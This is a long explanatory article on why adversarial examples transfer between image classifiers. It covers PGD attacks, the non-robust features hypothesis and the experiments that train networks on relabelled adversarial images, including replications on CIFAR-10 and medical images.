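# Non-robust features as an explanation of which models share adversarial vulnerabilities

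## What does it mean for two models to share an adversarial vulnerability?

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from thousands or millions of labelled pictures. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has changed slightly, within a fixed limit, so that a classifier mislabels it. A person usually can't see the change. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named these pictures in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They also reported that a picture altered to fool one network often fools another that was trained separately, which researchers call transfer.

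One explanation of transfer, the non-robust features hypothesis from 2019, is that the two networks fail together because both rely on the same patterns in the data. These patterns help predict the labels of ordinary pictures, but a tiny change to the pixels can reverse them. Testing this explanation requires careful definitions of what counts as an attack and what counts as two models failing together.

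### How an attack works

The perturbation budget, ε, limits the size of the change. An ℓ∞ budget caps the change to each pixel value separately. With ε = 8 on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, an attacker can change all the values at once, each by at most 8 in either direction. An ℓ2 budget caps the length of the whole change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), so an attacker can make larger changes to a few pixels or smaller changes to all of them.

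ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets are hard to compare directly. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. On a scale from 0 to 1, changing every number by 8/255 gives a change with an ℓ2 length of about 1.74. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) used an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and an ℓ2 budget of 2.5, so its ℓ2 attacks could make changes of greater ℓ2 length than its ℓ∞ attacks could.

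Nobody can try every change within the budget. Attackers use the network's gradient instead. A loss function measures how badly the network's output fits a given label, and training consists of adjusting the network's weights to bring the loss down. An attacker leaves the weights alone and asks how the loss would respond to a change in the pixels. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), goes like this:

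1. Start from the original picture x, or from a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for the correct label y at the current picture.
3. Move each pixel value by a small step α in whichever direction raises the loss.
4. If the total change now exceeds the budget, pull it back to the limit. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

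For an ℓ∞ budget, one round in symbols is

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)) ),

where L is the loss, ∇ₓ its gradient with respect to the pixels and Π the projection. Take a pixel value of 120 with ε = 8 and α = 2. If the gradient keeps pointing upward, the value climbs to 122, 124, 126 and 128, and then stays there, because the projection undoes every further step. Under an ℓ2 budget the attacker scales each step to a fixed length instead of taking signs.

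This version is untargeted, meaning that any wrong answer counts as a success. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a class t and steps *down* the loss for t, so the plus sign becomes a minus and y becomes t. This moves the picture toward whatever features the network uses to predict t.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, checked how much PGD's result depends on where it starts by running it from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The runs ended at many different altered pictures, but the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. This suggests that other attacks using the same gradient information are unlikely to find an altered picture with a much higher loss, though one could still exist within the perturbation budget.

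### Counting transfer

Computing the gradient requires the network's weights, which an outsider normally doesn't have. But an outsider can build adversarial examples on a surrogate model, whose weights they have, and try them on the target model. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, used this method on classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. With surrogates built from only 800 queries to each service, they made Amazon's classifier misclassify 96.19% of the adversarial examples and Google's 88.94%. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) attributes the surge of research on transfer to this use.

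The transfer rate is the share of adversarial examples built on the surrogate that also fool the target model. Take an invented case with ten classes. An attacker builds 1,000 targeted examples, all of which the surrogate places in the intended class, and shows them to the target model. The target model labels 400 correctly and 600 wrongly. Of the 600, it puts 450 in the intended class and 150 in some other wrong class. The transfer rate is 60%, and the rate for the intended class is 45%. ("Targeted" refers to the class the attacker aims at and has nothing to do with the target model.)

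The 450 is the more informative number. If the perturbation only made the target model less accurate, and its 600 mistakes were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, about 67 would be in the intended class. Real mistakes aren't spread evenly, since a model is more likely to mistake a cat for a dog than for a truck, but a gap as large as the one between 67 and 450 would mean that the two models respond to the same change in the same way.

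Published transfer rates vary a lot with the pair of models. Nakkiran built targeted examples on one ResNet-18, a common 18-layer network, and tested them on a freshly trained ResNet-18. The second network predicted the intended class for 52.1% of attacks under the ℓ∞ budget and 82.5% under the looser ℓ2 budget. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon note in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* that targeted examples tend to transfer less well than untargeted ones between different architectures.

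How often adversarial examples transfer between two models can also depend on which model they were built on. In *Generating Adversarial Examples with Controllable Non-Transferability*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) measured ordinary transfer on CIFAR-10 between ResNet-50 and VGG16, two networks of quite different design. Examples built on ResNet-50 fooled VGG16 74.78% of the time, while examples built on VGG16 fooled ResNet-50 only 43.18% of the time. Saying that two models share a vulnerability therefore combines two separate measurements, one in each direction.

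A transfer rate also needs a baseline, because every classifier gets some unaltered pictures wrong and random noise will add a few more errors. Only errors beyond this baseline count as transfer.

### Training against the attack

Adversarial training is the best-known defence. At each step of training, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD against the current network and then updated the weights on the altered pictures with their correct labels. They were looking for the weights that minimised the average of the largest loss any allowed change could produce. Their CIFAR-10 network, trained with a budget of 8 and seven PGD steps of size 2, classified 87.3% of ordinary test pictures correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. With standard training, the same architecture classified 95.2% of ordinary pictures correctly, so adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy by 7.9 percentage points.

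The same 2017 experiments also tested transfer. When Mądry and colleagues built seven-step PGD examples on a standard copy of the network, the robust network's accuracy fell only from 87.3% to 86.0%. Examples built on a second, independently trained robust copy lowered it to 64.2%. Both copies had the same architecture and task as the network under attack, so the difference in transfer came from how they were trained.

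### Why transfer is a puzzle

Szegedy and colleagues found that adversarial examples made for one network could also fool others, though the effect was less dramatic than later retellings suggest. They wrote that it would be natural to expect each network to have its own adversarial examples. Training depends heavily on chance, since the weights start from random values and the training set is only one sample of the pictures that could have been collected. If adversarial examples were by-products of those accidents, an attack on one network would not work on another.

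One experiment split the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, into two halves. Two small networks with different layer sizes, A and B, were trained on the first half, and a third, C, with the same layer sizes as A, was trained on the second. Test images were then altered by roughly the smallest amount that made A misclassify all of them. B misclassified 26.2% of these images. C misclassified 5.9%, compared with 2.4% when the images were altered by random noise of about the same size. The small difference between C's two error rates is only weak evidence that networks trained on different data share a vulnerability.

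Stretching the same alterations from an average distortion of about 0.06 to 0.1, on a brightness scale of 0 to 1, raised the error rate to 98% for B and 43% for C. Random noise of that size still caused error rates below 3%. The same direction is probably dangerous for all the networks, but they differ in how far an image must move along it to be misclassified. A transfer rate is therefore hard to interpret without the size of the distortion.

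In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) called this generalisation across architectures and training sets the most intriguing fact about adversarial examples, and attributed it to the largely linear behaviour of neural networks. Two years later, Papernot and colleagues showed that the effect extends well beyond neural networks. They split MNIST training data into five disjoint sets of 10,000 images and, for each of several techniques, trained one model on each set. At least 49% of adversarial examples transferred between neural networks, and more than 94% transferred between logistic regression models, which classify an image using weighted sums of its pixels. The perturbations were large, since each pixel could change by 0.3 on a 0-to-1 scale.

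Another experiment tested examples across techniques, using one model per technique and the full training set. A decision tree, which classifies by a chain of yes-or-no tests, misclassified 87.42% of the examples built on logistic regression. Neural networks were much more resistant, misclassifying between 0.82% and 38.27% of the examples built with other techniques.

Transfer alone doesn't prove that the data are responsible. Two networks might share a vulnerability because they have the same design and training procedure. That explanation is reasonable for a pair of ResNets, but less convincing for logistic regression and a decision tree, which have almost nothing in common except the task and the images.

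### Two worlds

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that shared vulnerabilities come from the data. Standard training rewards only accuracy, so a classifier will use any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns people can't see or wouldn't think of using. Some of these patterns are non-robust features. They help on ordinary pictures, but a change within the budget can remove or reverse their link with the label. Because the patterns are in the data, "any two models are likely to learn similar non-robust features", and an attack that reverses such a feature for one model also reverses it for the other.

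Nakkiran gives a rough illustration. Photographs of planes usually have blue backgrounds, so a targeted attack that turns a dog into a plane may well make the picture slightly bluer. Any classifier that has learned to associate blue with planes will respond. (Blue is at least a pattern that people can name. The hypothesis also covers many that they can't.)

The paper appeared in May 2019 and caused enough argument that the online journal Distill published six comments on it that August, introduced by *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019). In reply, *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) framed the dispute as a contrast between two worlds.

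In World 1, adversarial examples exploit quirks of the model. Suppose a classifier puts a large weight on some quantity that has no bearing on the label of a natural image. An attacker can then flip the classifier's answer by changing that quantity slightly. The classifier was wrong to be sensitive to it, and better training, for example with less overfitting, might eventually fix the problem.

In World 2, adversarial examples flip features that help to classify ordinary images. A classifier without any quirks would still be vulnerable if it used those features.

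Suppose a new model is trained only on adversarial images, each labeled with the class the attack was aiming for. In World 1 it should learn nothing useful for classifying ordinary images, while in World 2 it should classify them well. Ilyas and colleagues ran this experiment and got the World 2 result. World 2 also fits the lopsided transfer that Mądry and colleagues found in 2017, in which attacks made on a standard network had little effect on an adversarially trained one. This is expected if adversarial training stops a network from relying on the non-robust features that those attacks change.

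Many readers took the paper's title to mean that World 1, where adversarial examples are bugs, doesn't exist. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they hadn't claimed adversarial examples *cannot* be bugs. Earlier theoretical work had already shown that overfitting to a finite sample can produce vulnerability, and Nakkiran built adversarial examples for real networks that hardly transfer between models. Nakkiran thought that both worlds are real and that standard PGD mostly finds features. Engstrom and colleagues argued only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so models would still be vulnerable even if every bug were fixed.

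Ilyas and colleagues also didn't claim that the dataset is the only cause. A useful non-robust feature may exist in the data without every model learning it, perhaps because only certain architectures can. The hypothesis can therefore account for a pair like VGG16 and ResNet-50, where many attacks transfer and many don't, by supposing that the two networks' features overlap only in part. But the same supposition could account for almost any transfer rate. To do more than redescribe the transfer rates, the hypothesis needs a way to identify which features two models share without checking whether the same attacks work on both. That requires a definition of "feature" exact enough to measure. Their definition is still in use, for instance in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026).

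## What is a non-robust feature, and why would two models learn the same ones?

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that takes a picture x and returns a number. One feature might measure how furry the picture looks, and another might add up pixels in a pattern that no person would think of. The researchers scale every feature to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data, so that multiplying a feature by ten doesn't make it look more useful.

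The formulas use two classes, with the label y equal to +1 or −1. E is the average over the distribution of pictures and labels.

- A feature is **ρ-useful** if E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ above zero. The product y · f(x) is positive when f has the same sign as the label, so a useful feature tends to be high for one class and low for the other.
- A useful feature is **γ-robustly useful** if E[ inf y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ above zero. Here δ is a change within the perturbation budget, and inf is the lowest value that any such change can produce. The attacker chooses δ separately for each picture.
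- A feature is **useful but non-robust** if it is ρ-useful but the average under attack falls below zero.

A classifier is then the sign of a weighted sum of features, b + Σ w_f · f(x), where w_f is the weight on feature f and b is a constant. In a deep network, the features are the outputs of the second-to-last layer, and the last layer computes the weighted sum.

### An example with two features

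Suppose a classifier sees only two numerical features of each picture. Feature 1 averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. Feature 2 averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Within each class, both features follow bell curves and vary independently. An attacker can change each feature by up to 0.2.

After scaling, feature 1 has a usefulness of 0.71 and feature 2 has 0.89. Feature 2 predicts the label better, even though its values are tiny, because the two classes barely overlap on it. Used alone, it would label 97.7% of pictures correctly, compared with 84.1% for feature 1.

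The attack reverses the ranking of the two features by usefulness. Feature 1 is robust because its usefulness drops only to 0.57. Feature 2's usefulness falls to −0.89, because a shift of 0.2 moves its average from 0.1 to −0.1, which was the other class's average before the attack. Robustness depends on the attacker's budget as well as on the data, and with a budget of 0.05, feature 2 would count as robust too.

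### Why ordinary training ignores robustness

The simplest loss that Ilyas and colleagues consider is the negative of the average of y times the classifier's sum. If the two classes are equally common, the constant b drops out and the loss becomes

− Σ w_f · E[ y · f(x) ].

Each feature lowers the loss by its weight times its usefulness. Robustness doesn't appear anywhere in the formula, so a tail and an invisible pixel pattern with the same usefulness are worth the same. (This loss is too simple for real training, since larger weights always lower it. But the usual losses also depend only on unaltered pictures.)

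In the example, the most accurate classifier weights each feature by its class average divided by its variance. The weights are 1/1 = 1 for feature 1 and 0.1/0.0025 = 40 for feature 2, and the classifier is 98.7% accurate. For a typical picture with label +1, the score is 1 + 4 = 5, so four fifths of it comes from feature 2, the non-robust feature.

Under adversarial training with a budget of 0.2, any weight on feature 2 increases the loss, so the best weights are (1, 0).

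### From shared data to shared mistakes

The argument from these definitions to transfer goes in five steps:

1. The data contain useful non-robust features.
2. Standard training puts weight on useful features whether or not they are robust.
3. Two models trained on separate samples from the same distribution are therefore likely to learn similar non-robust features.
4. An attack on one model reverses some of the non-robust features that it uses.
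5. The same change misleads the other model, provided that it uses those features "in a similar manner".

The definitions give the least support to the condition in step 5. A feature can be useful in the data while a model gives it little weight or never learns to compute it. Ilyas and colleagues write that a classifier will use any useful feature in its set F, but their framework takes F as given and does not explain which features end up in it for a particular architecture.

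The example shows why this premise matters. An attacker attacks the model with weights (1, 40) by moving feature 2 by 0.2 against the label, then tries the same altered pictures on two other models.

| Weights on features 1 and 2 | Accuracy before the attack | Accuracy after the attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 40) | 98.7% | 9.0% |
| (1, 10) | 96.3% | 50.0% |
| (1, 0) | 84.1% | 84.1% |

For the (1, 40) model, the average score on a picture with label +1 falls from 5 to −3. For the (1, 10) model it falls from 2 to 0, so its predictions are no better than chance. The (1, 0) model's average score does not change.

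The first two models differ in accuracy by only 2.4 percentage points on ordinary pictures, and both have learned feature 2, yet the attack does far more damage to one than to the other. Models can rely on the same non-robust feature to different degrees, and similar accuracy is weak evidence that they rely on it equally. The weights (1, 10) are the best choice against a weaker attacker, who can move each feature by about 0.077.

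Transfer is also stronger in one direction than the other. An attack on the (1, 0) model can exploit only feature 1. Moving that feature by 0.2 lowers the (1, 0) model's accuracy from 84.1% to 78.8%, but it lowers the (1, 40) model's accuracy only from 98.7% to 98.4%.

### How alike are separately trained networks?

Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022) provide evidence on whether real networks use features in a similar way. In *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, they trained several architectures on CIFAR-10, each from several random starting points. To compare two networks, they picked three training images, took the plane through them and checked whether the networks gave the same label at each of 2,500 points on it. They did this for 500 planes.

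With a standard optimiser, pairs of ResNet-18s agreed on 83.74% of the points, pairs of small vision transformers on 75.13%, and pairs of MLP-Mixers on 66.51%. The last two architectures process images in patches. Convolutional networks (the family that includes ResNet and VGG) also resembled one another across architectures, while transformers and Mixers differed from them and from each other. These results support the premise more for convolutional networks than for mixed pairs, but only indirectly, because the points lie between natural images and not along adversarial perturbations.

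There is also evidence that the data cause some of the similarity. *Let's Agree to Agree* (2019) reports that networks learn to classify images in real datasets in a similar order, even when each trains on a different sample from the same distribution. On some synthetic datasets, the order changed with the random starting point, even within one architecture. These results are roughly what step 3 would predict, but two networks could learn to classify the same images in the same order using different features.

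Newer work gives less support to the idea that two models learn the same non-robust features. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared the input regions that different classifiers are sensitive to under attack. The similarity was near zero between standard classifiers and consistently positive between robust ones, and attack transfer followed the same pattern. This is hard to reconcile with Nakkiran's ℓ∞ attacks, about half of which transferred between two standard ResNet-18s. Those two networks had the same architecture, which may explain part of the difference.

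Whether two models count as having learned similar features may also depend on how similarity is measured. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that different ways of scoring the similarity of two models' internal representations give inconsistent answers. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) reviews earlier studies reporting that networks can form distinct intermediate representations when only the random seed changes, and that training data and objective often matter more than architecture.

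### What the Gaussian model proves

Ilyas and colleagues also analysed a case where vulnerability can be calculated exactly. Pictures in the two classes follow Gaussian distributions in d dimensions, centred at μ and −μ, with the same spread. The learner estimates the centre and the spread, then assigns each new picture to the class that fits it better.

An attacker in this model has to keep the ordinary ℓ2 length of a change small, but the classifier responds to the change's Mahalanobis distance, which measures it relative to how much the data normally vary in that direction. In the two-feature example, a move of 0.2 has the same ℓ2 length along either feature, but it is a fifth of a standard deviation along feature 1 and four standard deviations along feature 2.

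Theorem 1 expresses the vulnerability as a mismatch between these two distances. If σᵢ is the variance of the data in direction i, and C sets how heavily the attacker pays for a larger change, the attack raises the learner's loss by

Σᵢ [ 1 + 1/(Cσᵢ − 1) ]² − d.

For a fixed total variance, the loss added by the attack is smallest when the variance is equal in every direction. For example, with two directions, a total variance of 2 and C = 2, the attack adds 6 to the loss if the variances are 1 and 1, but about 36 if they are 1.4 and 0.6. Nearly all of that 36 comes from the narrow direction. A second theorem shows that in robust learning, as the attacker's budget grows, the learner treats narrow directions as if they were wider, and so relies on them less.

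The theorem ties vulnerability to the geometry of the data, since its learner estimates that geometry without error. But the loss measures how badly a picture fits its own class, so a higher loss doesn't always mean a wrong label.

More importantly for transfer, Theorem 1 covers only one classifier. Two learners with unlimited data would arrive at the same centre and spread, and hence the same classifier, so every attack would transfer between them. The theorem doesn't cover the difficult case, in which two networks have learned different functions from the same data.

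Other theoretical work does consider more than one model:

- *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) studies a similar Gaussian setting in which the learner has seen too few samples. An attacker can make the two classes so alike that no classifier does well, so the same attack works on all of them.
- *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) proves, for an assumed model of how the data arise, that two classifiers with very low error must have some adversarial perturbations in common. It doesn't follow that an attack on one classifier will find them.
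- *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* (2018) shows that linear classifiers which do well on similar datasets are often vulnerable in some common direction, however they were trained. The result puts no limit on how far the attacker must go in that direction.
- *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) gives conditions under which attacks transfer, and also a task on which they fail to transfer between linear and quadratic models.

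The last of these is a counterexample showing that vulnerability in both models doesn't guarantee that their adversarial directions overlap. Ilyas and colleagues cite the same paper for its finding that the adversarial directions of different models do overlap, and they suggest that the overlap consists of non-robust features.

### Useful features with useless parts

Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, went looking for non-robust features in the simplest place, linear functions of the pixels. For a linear feature, usefulness under attack splits into two terms:

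E[ y · f(x) ] − ε · (how far one unit of budget can move the feature) / (the feature's natural spread).

The first term is ordinary usefulness, and the second is a penalty for fragility. In the two-feature example, the penalty for feature 2 is 1.79, twice its usefulness.

Goh applied this to the trucks and frogs in CIFAR-10, using the main directions in which the images vary as the features. The fine-grained directions were less robust but also less useful, and none was clearly both useful and non-robust. Goh then built such features in two ways.

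One way to build a non-robust feature is to add up many weak features, which Goh called an ensemble. For example, 100 independent measurements might each average +0.1 for one class and −0.1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. Any one of them labels 54% of pictures correctly, but their sum labels 84% correctly. An attacker who shifts each measurement by 0.2 toward the wrong class lowers that to 16%. Each measurement carries a little information about the label, and the attack reverses all of it. Goh considered this the closest match to what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind.

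The other construction is a "contaminated" feature, which mixes a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one. For instance, we can add 20 times a new feature 3 to feature 1 from the example. Feature 3 hovers around zero in both classes, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The mixture still has a usefulness of 0.58, but moving feature 3 by 0.2 shifts the mixture by 4, which outweighs feature 1's average of 1. By the formal definition, the mixture is a useful, non-robust feature, although its useful part is robust and its fragile part is unrelated to the label.

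This matters for transfer because nothing would lead a second model to mix in the same useless measurement. It could use feature 1 alone or contaminate it with something else, and then the attack on feature 3 would not affect the model. A contaminated feature is a World 1 bug, but the definition puts it in the same category as the ensemble.

Ilyas and colleagues accept the point about the definition. Engstrom and colleagues replied that the experiments rule out this kind of feature even though the theory doesn't. They pointed to the experiment with relabelled adversarial images, in the version (D_det) where a fixed rule picks the intended class from the original one. If the attacked features were contaminated, the attack would change only the useless part. The robust part would still indicate the original class, so a new model would learn to connect it with the wrong label and would fail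 on ordinary pictures. But the models trained on D_det generalised to ordinary pictures.

 Goh agreed that the experiment tells the two constructions apart, and described finding a definition that does the same as an open problem.

### Does every dataset have non-robust features?

Nakkiran objected more broadly that the definition is vacuous. Every distribution has non-robust features under this definition, so we learn nothing about a dataset from the fact that it has some. For every robust feature f, there is also a non-robust feature f′ that takes the same values on all the data.

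Such a twin is easy to construct. Digital images store brightness in steps of 1/255 on a scale from 0 to 1. Let f′ equal f when every pixel value is a multiple of 1/255, and −f otherwise. The two functions agree on every stored image, so they are equally useful. But changing one pixel of a stored image by 0.001 flips the sign of f′ and barely changes f.

No one expects a network to learn this f′. Nakkiran's point is that whether non-robust features matter depends on which functions a family of classifiers tends to learn, not just on the data. Nakkiran wanted a definition based only on the geometry of the data, but didn't know of a satisfactory one.

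Engstrom and colleagues responded at length to Nakkiran's experiments but not to this objection. Their closest reply is that a model needn't learn every non-robust feature available in the data, which concedes most of the objection. If such features always exist, step 1 of the argument for transfer is true of any dataset, so the explanation has to come from steps 2, 3 and 5, which concern what models learn. The experiments can still support those steps, because a network trained on adversarial images can pick up only features that networks are able to learn.

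Later papers narrow the definition in several ways. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) counts only the units in a network's second-to-last layer as features, which excludes functions that no network computes. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (2022) discusses an alternative definition, in which a feature is non-robust if an attacker can make its distribution in one class nearly match its distribution in the other. Feature 2 in the example is non-robust by this definition, because moving each class 0.1 toward the middle makes the two distributions identical.

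Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, derived features from the neural tangent kernel, a fixed function that describes how training an extremely wide network on one picture affects its output for another. The kernel splits the trained network's prediction into a sum of parts, and they treated each part as a feature. They measured each feature's accuracy on CIFAR-10's cars and planes, with and without an attack. Many of the first 100 features were useful but non-robust, and these looked random to people.

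They also found that features were fairly consistent across architectures, as step 3 requires. But the comparison they displayed covers the first five features for seven architectures, and the first features tend to be the robust ones, so it is weaker evidence that different architectures share the *non-robust* ones.

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* gives the most practical test of whether an attack changed features of the data. Crawford and colleagues train four more copies of the attacked model from different random seeds and measure how far an adversarial example shifts the copies' average prediction. They take a large shift as evidence that the attack changed such features, and they call the example an adversarial bug if the prediction barely shifts. The method assumes that copies trained from different seeds have very similar decision boundaries, which they acknowledge is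 probably false for some architectures and datasets.

This is a sensible way to sort adversarial examples, but it would be circular as an explanation of transfer, because the measurement is itself a test of transfer.

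## What happens when a model is trained only on relabelled adversarial images?

To distinguish World 1 from World 2, researchers train a new network only on adversarial images, each labelled with the attack's intended class. In the version Ilyas and colleagues ran in 2019, nearly all the training images looked mislabelled to a person.

### Building the training sets

For CIFAR-10, the procedure was:

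1. Train a standard ResNet-50 on the ordinary training images.
2. Take a training image x with its correct label y, and choose an intended class t.
3. Run targeted PGD against the ResNet-50, starting from x and aiming for t, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 and 100 steps of length 0.1.
4. Store the altered image with the label t and discard y.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every training image.
6. Train a new network on the stored images alone, using standard training.
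7. Measure its accuracy on the ordinary test set.

There are two versions, which differ only in how step 2 picks t. For D_rand, t is drawn at random from all ten classes, including y, so about a tenth of the images keep their correct label and the rest are spread evenly over the nine wrong ones. What a person sees in an image doesn't help predict its label, so a network that learned only visible features would score about 10% on the test set, the same as guessing.

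For D_det, t is always the next class in CIFAR-10's list, so every altered image of a deer gets the label "dog" and every altered image of a dog gets the label "frog".

D_det is a harder test than D_rand. The visible features in D_rand are useless for predicting the labels, so the new network loses nothing by ignoring them. In D_det they predict the training labels very well, but those labels don't match what the images show. A network that learns to label deer-like images "dog" and dog-like images "frog" will do well in training and then label the dogs in the test set as frogs. To score well on ordinary images, it must also learn the features that the attack changed and give them more weight than the visible ones.

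The two-feature example from the previous section, where feature 1 is robust and feature 2 is not, shows how this can happen. Suppose an attacker shifts feature 2 by 0.2 toward the other class in every picture and then swaps the labels. Pictures that now have the label −1 average +1 on feature 1 and −0.1 on feature 2. The most accurate classifier for this new training set has the weights (−1, 40), so it uses feature 1 backwards. It still labels 91.0% of ordinary pictures correctly, because the contribution of feature 2 outweighs the error from feature 1.

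### Accuracy on ordinary images

Ilyas and colleagues ran the experiment on CIFAR-10 and on Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in nine broad groups such as dogs, birds and insects. For Restricted ImageNet, they limited each adversarial perturbation to an ℓ2 norm of at most 3.

| Ordinary test images | Accuracy after training on D_det | After training on D_rand | After training on ordinary images |
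| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.7% | 63.3% | 95.3% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 64.4% | 87.9% | 96.6% |

If the attacks had exploited only quirks of the first ResNet-50, the CIFAR-10 scores would have been about 10% for D_rand and close to zero for D_det. So the perturbations must contain information about what ordinary members of class t look like, in a form that a new network can learn and use.

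The Restricted ImageNet scores look much better than the CIFAR-10 ones, but the two are hard to compare. Dogs make up 118 of the 203 original ImageNet classes in the set, so unless someone rebalances the groups, a model that always answers "dog" would score about 58%. This doesn't account for the results, because neither training set would teach a network to answer "dog" by default. The labels in D_rand are spread evenly over the groups, and the most common label in D_det isn't "dog". But the totals still depend heavily on how well the networks recognise dogs.

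Training on either set gives accuracy far below the ordinary 95.3% on CIFAR-10. This isn't surprising because, as *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* points out, altered images follow a different distribution from ordinary ones, and the perturbations may not cover a wide enough range of features.

The second network learned these features without access to the first one's weights. This matters for transfer because it is good evidence that separately trained networks *can* learn the same non-robust features. It is weaker evidence that they do so when trained on ordinary data, for two reasons. D_rand leaves a network little else to learn, and 100 steps of attack may make the non-robust features stronger than they are in natural photographs. D_det avoids the first problem, because its visible features also predict the training labels, but not the second.

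### Controls

Ilyas and colleagues also tested whether any procedure that alters and relabels images would give a network something to learn from. They built both sets again, but attacked a robust ResNet-50 instead of a standard one. Attacks limited to the same small perturbations rarely change a robust model's prediction, so they shouldn't produce non-robust features that predict t.

The new networks did far worse on CIFAR-10. Accuracy at the end of training was 25.2% for D_rand (down from 63.3%) and 5.8% for D_det (down from 43.7%). Accuracy fell as training went on, but the researchers had no principled way to stop earlier, because any validation images they held back would have had the same altered labels.

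The D_det network's 5.8% accuracy is below the 10% that guessing would give, which suggests that it had learned the wrong labels well. Ilyas and colleagues confirmed this by moving every test label to the next class, the same rule used to label D_det.

| Model attacked to build D_det | Accuracy with correct test labels | Accuracy with shifted test labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 43.7% | 16.2% |
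| Robust | 5.8% | 65.5% |

With a robust source model, the network mostly learned the visible features, so it classified dogs as frogs. It predicted the correct label more than twice as often as the shifted one when the source model was standard.

The same reversal appears in the two-feature example. Someone attacking the (1, 0) model, which uses only feature 1, can lower that feature's average from 1 to 0.8 but has no reason to change feature 2. After we swap the labels, both features still point to the old class, so the best weights for the new set are (−0.8, −40). This classifier gets 1.3% of ordinary images right, or 98.7% if we swap the test labels as well.

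A network trained on the standard D_det gave the correct label 43.7% of the time and the shifted label 16.2% of the time. The other eight classes made up the remaining 40.1%, or about 5% each on average, so the shifted label was about three times as common as a typical other mistake. The network had learned some of the misleading visible features but relied on them less than on the non-robust features.

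The robust-source D_rand result is harder to dismiss because its 25.2% accuracy is well above chance. Some of the accuracy on D_rand may come from robust features that the attack changed slightly, which is one reason to trust D_det more.

The D_rand network scored 55% and the D_det network 44% on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set of similar photographs. Researchers have used the original CIFAR-10 test set so often that their choices may have become tuned to it. But both networks did better on CIFAR-10.1 than the usual relation between scores on the two test sets would predict, so this overfitting is unlikely to explain their scores on the original set.

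### The 2026 replication

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 in January 2026. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, they report 62.0% accuracy after training on D_rand, almost the same as the original 63.3%, and 33.4% after training on D_det, about ten points lower than the original 43.7%.

The lower D_det score is still more than three times what guessing would give, and visible features could only have lowered it. So the main finding holds up, but the size of the effect seems to depend on experimental details. The perturbation budget might matter, but Crawford and colleagues don't give it for these two sets. Data augmentation (random changes to the training images) might matter too. Ilyas and colleagues used it for their CIFAR-10 D_rand network but not for the D_det one, whereas the replication's usual training recipe includes flips, crops, small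 rotations and colour changes.

### Medical images

CIFAR-10 and ImageNet both contain photographs of everyday things, so the result could be specific to such images. *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) tried the random-label version on five medical tasks from the MedMNIST collection. The tasks include CT, ultrasound and microscope images of tissue.

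For each task they trained a WRN-16-8, a wide 16-layer convolutional network, and kept the training images that it classified correctly. They perturbed these images towards random classes, using 100 steps of PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. They then trained a new WRN-16-8 on the relabelled adversarial images. The scores are balanced accuracies, which average over the classes so that common diagnoses don't dominate.

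All five new networks clearly beat chance. On PathMNIST, a tissue task with nine classes, accuracy was 59.24% (chance is 11%). On PneumoniaMNIST, a two-class task, it was 81.62% (chance is 50%). An adversarially trained network scored 83.68% on PneumoniaMNIST, so patterns that a radiologist can't see were almost as useful there as the robust ones.

Non-robust features also seem to help networks trained in the ordinary way. On PathMNIST, a standard network scored 88.55% and an adversarially trained one 76.08%. (Adversarial training changes other things too, so we can't credit the whole gap to non-robust features.)

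The adversarially trained network overtook the standard one when Mouton and colleagues tested both on images corrupted by blur, noise, altered contrast and so on. Averaged over the corruptions, the standard network's accuracy on PathMNIST dropped to 24.89%, while the adversarially trained one kept 45.78%. On OctMNIST, a set of retinal scans, the scores were 27.72% and 60.90%. Networks trained only on the relabelled images mostly fell to just above chance. The PneumoniaMNIST one still did well, so a feature that an attacker can easily reverse isn't necessarily fragile against blur or noise.

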